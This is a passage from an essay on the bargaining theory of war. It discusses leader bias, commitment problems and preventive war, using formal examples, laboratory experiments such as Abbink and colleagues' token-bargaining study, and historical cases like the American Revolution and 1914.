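All these explanations treat each state as a single actor, but a leader may gain from a war that hurts his country. Suppose A's leader bears none of the costs of war and would gain $25 personally from fighting over the $100, perhaps because it would help him stay in office. At even odds, war is worth $75 to him. B, with costs of $20, will concede at most $70, so no deal is possible, even though A's citizens would prefer any share above $30 to war. Escaping the costs would not prevent a deal by itself, because without the personal gain the leader would accept $50, and B would still concede up to $70.

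Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli developed this idea in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They call a leader biased if his share of the gains from war differs from his share of the costs. If neither leader is biased and agreements are enforceable, some payment from one country to the other will prevent war, but if the bias is strong enough, no payment will. They also show that a country can benefit from having a biased leader. In the example, a leader who escapes the costs of war but gains nothing else from it will hold out for $50, whereas his citizens would settle for $30, so B has to offer more.

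Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans tested how leaders' incentives affect conflict in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), using more than 80 years of data. They argue that leaders who expect to leave office by regular means, such as an election, have more to lose from conflict than leaders who fear a coup or a revolution. They found that leaders at risk of forcible removal were more likely to start conflicts. But governments threatened by coups differ from others in many ways, so the risk of removal may not be the cause. The finding does little to explain the Iraq War, since Bush faced an election and not a coup.

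Fearon's proof applies to states that bear the costs of their own wars, so agency problems do not refute it. A researcher can keep the same method and replace the state's reservation price with the leader's. But the extended theory can explain war without private information or a commitment problem, and war is not a failure for the leader who chooses it. If many wars begin this way, Fearon's two mechanisms matter less than his theory suggests.

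Self-deception is harder to fit into the theory than selfishness, because a selfish leader can still weigh the odds correctly. Lake and Wan cite behavioral research on how leaders' judgments go wrong, such as Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), which found that leaders judge an adversary's intentions largely from vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies focus on its military strength. This is the kind of specific bias that Debs and Monteiro asked for, since researchers can look for it in other cases.

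Lake and Wan see doubts about whether decision-makers are rational as the main challenge to bargaining theory, which is now established. They report that many scholars have responded by studying leaders' incentives, which lets them explain seemingly irrational wars while still assuming rationality. They list Lake's 2010 article as part of this work, although he called for a new behavioral theory in that article.

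## How many wars do commitment problems cause?

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Gartzke argues that commitment problems lead only to wars that are "intense and relatively rare." He infers this from theory and acknowledges that nobody knows what share of wars commitment problems actually cause. He also doubts that Taylor's distinction between preventive wars and wars of conquest would mean much to a rational state.

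### Can a preventive war end in a settlement?

Gartzke's argument starts from how wars end. If state A attacks because it can't trust a stronger state B to keep a promise, the fighting has to remove that worry before A can stop. Crippling B may not help, because B then has to fear what A will do with its new advantage. If some settlement would solve the problem, two fully informed states should agree to it before the war. If such a settlement exists but the states are unsure about each other, private information is the real cause of the war. If no settlement would work, they must fight until one of them cannot continue. States should foresee this and avoid such wars in all but extreme situations.

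He thinks solutions exist in principle. A rising state could stake its reputation on a formal agreement, or give the other state something in advance that is hard to take back, such as infrastructure.

The two-period example of preventive war assumes that a war settles ownership of the prize for good, so it doesn't address how wars end. Real wars are usually less final. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) count 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 as ending while both sides could still fight. A theory of preventive war therefore has to explain how limited fighting can solve a commitment problem.

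The fighting may stop the shift in power. Suppose A, the declining state in the example, can launch a limited strike that costs each side 5 and keeps A's chance of winning at 0.8 in both periods. All-out war after the strike would be worth 150 to A and 30 to B, and settling instead would save them a combined 20. If they share the saving equally, A gets 160 and B gets 40, or 155 and 35 after the cost of the strike. That is better for A than all-out war (150) or peace without a strike (at most 130). Gartzke's argument assumes that the settlement that ends a war was also available before it. In this example it wasn't available, because B would have broken it after growing stronger.

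Leventoğlu and Slantchev reply directly to Gartzke with another possibility. They model war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Either side can break a peace by attacking without warning, and an attacker that achieves surprise runs no risk of collapsing in that battle. Peace therefore requires each side to threaten enough further fighting to make a surprise attack unattractive. The threat is hard to believe, because both sides know they would rather settle at the next opportunity than keep fighting. But each battle destroys some of what an attacker could seize, so eventually even a weak threat is enough to deter a surprise attack.

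In their example, two equal sides, each with 30 units of resources, dispute a prize worth 12. Each side loses 1 unit per battle, and each battle has an 18 percent chance of making one side collapse. If neither collapses, they make peace after 12 battles. Splitting the prize evenly then leaves each with 24 units, less than the 30 it started with. Both sides can foresee this but fight anyway, because neither can trust the other not to attack. So, contrary to what Gartzke thought, the expectation of a ruinous war does not always deter states.

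The example works less well as a description of how wars usually end. The chance of getting through 12 battles without a collapse is 0.82 to the twelfth power, or about 9 percent, so the great majority of these wars would end with one side's defeat. The shift in power also comes from surprise attack, whereas Gartzke was mainly concerned with rising states. Leventoğlu and Slantchev refute his claim that fully informed states cannot reach a settlement once they have a reason to fight, but their proof that such a settlement is possible gives little evidence of how often one occurs.

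### One mechanism or a catch-all label?

Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information, partly because it explains long wars badly. Fighting should reveal how strong and how resolved each side is, and Fearon observed that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually know this. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Long wars between states are less common. The 78 interstate wars of 1816–1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 13 went on for three years or more. If long wars are the ones that need a commitment problem, this evidence fits Gartzke's "intense and relatively rare" fairly well for interstate wars, and much less well for civil wars. (Duration is a rough guide, since a successful preventive strike could be over in days.)

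Powell also objects that the standard models of private information don't fit the 1930s. In these models, a state that knows what its opponent would settle for would always rather concede it than fight, however much that is. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made growing concessions to find out, but it became more willing to fight as it learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

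Germany may still have misjudged Britain, which had backed down over Czechoslovakia and might have done so again over Poland. Powell accepts that such a misjudgment could explain the events of 1939, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's plans for an all-out air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940 in the same way. His evidence is good against a purely informational account but weaker as support for a commitment problem, because ruling out one cause leaves several others.

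His positive case is that the same mechanism lies behind preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over things that confer power. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting now, and M₁′ what the rising state could secure by fighting in the next period. B is the value of everything they have to divide from now on, and δ is the weight they give the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

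δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side of the inequality is the shift in power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. First-strike advantages fit this condition because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the opponent. Territory fits if a small concession, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the odds of victory.

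These shifts have to be large. If war destroys a fifth of the value in dispute, and the states care about the future almost as much as the present, a rising state's chance of winning must jump by more than 25 percentage points to cause a preventive war. The increase in a state's chance of winning from striking first instead of being struck must be at least as large, and so must the increase from gaining the mountain pass. In general, if war destroys a fraction d of the value, the threshold is d/(1 − d). If war destroys half, the threshold is 100 percentage points, so none of the three mechanisms can produce a war.

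This gives some support to Gartzke's argument about deterrence, though he did not make the point himself. Ordinary economic growth seldom changes the odds of victory that much before two states have a chance to renegotiate. A nuclear weapon might, but Debs and Monteiro found that a state can deter a rival's nuclear program if it can detect it. But the threshold depends on treating war as a single event with a known total cost. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, where states decide on one battle at a time, the eventual cost can exceed the value of the prize.

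Powell warns that "commitment problem" will become a catch-all label if the inability to make binding promises leads to war differently in every case. His own definition is still broad. Because of his lottery argument, it covers wars over indivisible stakes and wars fought by leaders who like to gamble. He also describes a commitment problem inside governments, where a faction that expects to lose power under a peace settlement may choose war because its domestic rivals cannot credibly promise to share the gains from peace. Another scholar might attribute that war to an agency problem.

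### What happens in the laboratory?

Experimenters can create a shift in power and see whether people fight over it. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) found that a commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and that adding private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This is evidence against treating private information as the more important cause, but only in situations that already contain a commitment problem.

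*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022) reports smaller effects from experiments with 470 participants at a Chinese university. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes the offers, and the declining player can accept or fight for all 20 tokens, which costs each player 5. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

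The declining player earns an average of 11 tokens by fighting at once (0.8 × 20 − 5). The rising player can hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to add any in the second, so a self-interested declining player should always fight. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Theory predicts | Declining player fought in first stage |
|---|---|---|
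| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance is 70%, not 80% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of most of these changes, but it predicts the levels poorly. Making the second offer binding removes the commitment problem, yet fighting fell by only about 12 percentage points. If the remaining fights had other causes, the commitment problem accounts for roughly a fifth of baseline fighting. Some of the rest came from low offers. In 42 percent of cases, rising players who could bind themselves offered fewer than 11 tokens in total. But even when they offered 11 or more, declining players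 fought 32 percent of the time.

The results on cost support Gartzke. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, declining players fought only 7.8 percent of the time. Communication nearly halved the baseline rate of fighting, even though the messages weren't binding.

Repeated dealings seem to make preventive war more likely in one way and less likely in another, and rival states face both effects at once. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley studied bargaining in which the players' strength changed and the game might continue for more rounds. According to Abbink and colleagues, he found more preventive wars when the future mattered more. A longer future gives a declining player more to lose from the shift in strength. In the repeated condition of Abbink and colleagues, by contrast, each pair started a fresh two-stage game every round,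 so players could build a reputation without having more to lose from the shift.

Declining players may also be reacting emotionally. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two experiments that measured skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, while bargaining power changed. Participants rejected offers, as the theory predicts. This behavior could come partly from fear or anger, whereas standard models attribute it purely to calculation.

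Experiments are the best evidence that shifting power can itself cause fighting, because the researcher controls the shift. That control also means they cannot show how often governments face shifts of that size. Unlike leaders, the participants also knew the exact odds.

### Rising powers and rebellious colonies

In the best-known count of historical cases, Graham Allison examined 16 in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war, as Abbink and colleagues report. Commitment problems may not have caused all 12 wars, since rivals close to equal in strength may also fight because they disagree about who is stronger. Peaceful cases are also easy to miss, because a rising power that gets what it wants quietly may never look like a challenger.

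Comparing similar cases with different outcomes can help show when commitment problems cause war. Britain had 26 colonies in the Americas in the 1770s, and only 13 rebelled. The taxes in dispute were small and Parliament had repealed most of them, which suggests that the two sides could have found acceptable terms. Making any terms last was harder, because no Parliament could bind its successors. Tax revenue would also have let London pay the colonial governors, who had depended on the local assemblies for their salaries. The right to tax was therefore itself a source of power, like the islands Finland refused to cede in 1939.

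Seats in Parliament might have reassured the colonists, but British conservatives feared this would strengthen demands for a wider franchise at home. The colonies also had trouble making credible promises. The British government wanted to limit smuggling and settlement in the West, but merchants and land speculators had great influence in the colonial assemblies. No colony had much reason to restrain its people if its neighbors did not.

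These problems were milder in the Caribbean and Canada. More than 40 members of Parliament had West Indian connections in 1766, so the Caribbean planters already had influence there, and the Canadian colonies had little demand for western land. The pattern fits a commitment problem, but the Caribbean colonies also differed in other ways. Their planters needed British forces to guard against slave revolts and French attack, and British tariffs to sell their sugar, so they had good reason to stay loyal even if they trusted Parliament no more than Bostonians did.

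The American Revolutionary War also fits other explanations. People on both sides of the Atlantic could see that the colonies were growing stronger, which gave Britain a motive for preventive war, and Britain misjudged the colonists' resolve. Coe counts the war among those caused by the cost of peace.

### Why there is no agreed count

To count these wars, a researcher would first have to measure the shifts in power that leaders expected, which may differ greatly from the shifts that occurred. Debs and Monteiro attribute the 2003 invasion of Iraq to fear of a coming shift, but Iraq had no active nuclear program, so data on actual military strength would show no such shift. War can also prevent the shift that provoked it. Figures on economic output or army size are easier to collect, but they omit shifts that leaders wrongly expected and shifts that war prevented.

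Working backward from wars introduces a different bias. Historians who look for fear of decline before a war will often find it, because leaders worry about decline in peacetime too. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war, and that the government would then have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. If war had followed, this letter, which Powell quotes, would look like strong evidence of a preventive war. A fair test has to include the occasions when leaders had such thoughts and did not attack.

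Even with perfect records, researchers would have to decide which wars to count. Fearon found both private information and a preventive motive in the crisis of 1914. A researcher who counts every war in which some leader feared decline will include 1914, while one who counts only wars that this fear could have caused by itself may leave it out. Taylor's claim is more plausible under the broader definition and Gartzke's under the narrower one, so they disagree less than they seem to. Taylor was also writing about great powers over seventy years, and these are the states most likely to fear each other's growth. Even if his claim is true of them, it may not apply to the many wars in which at least one side was a small state.
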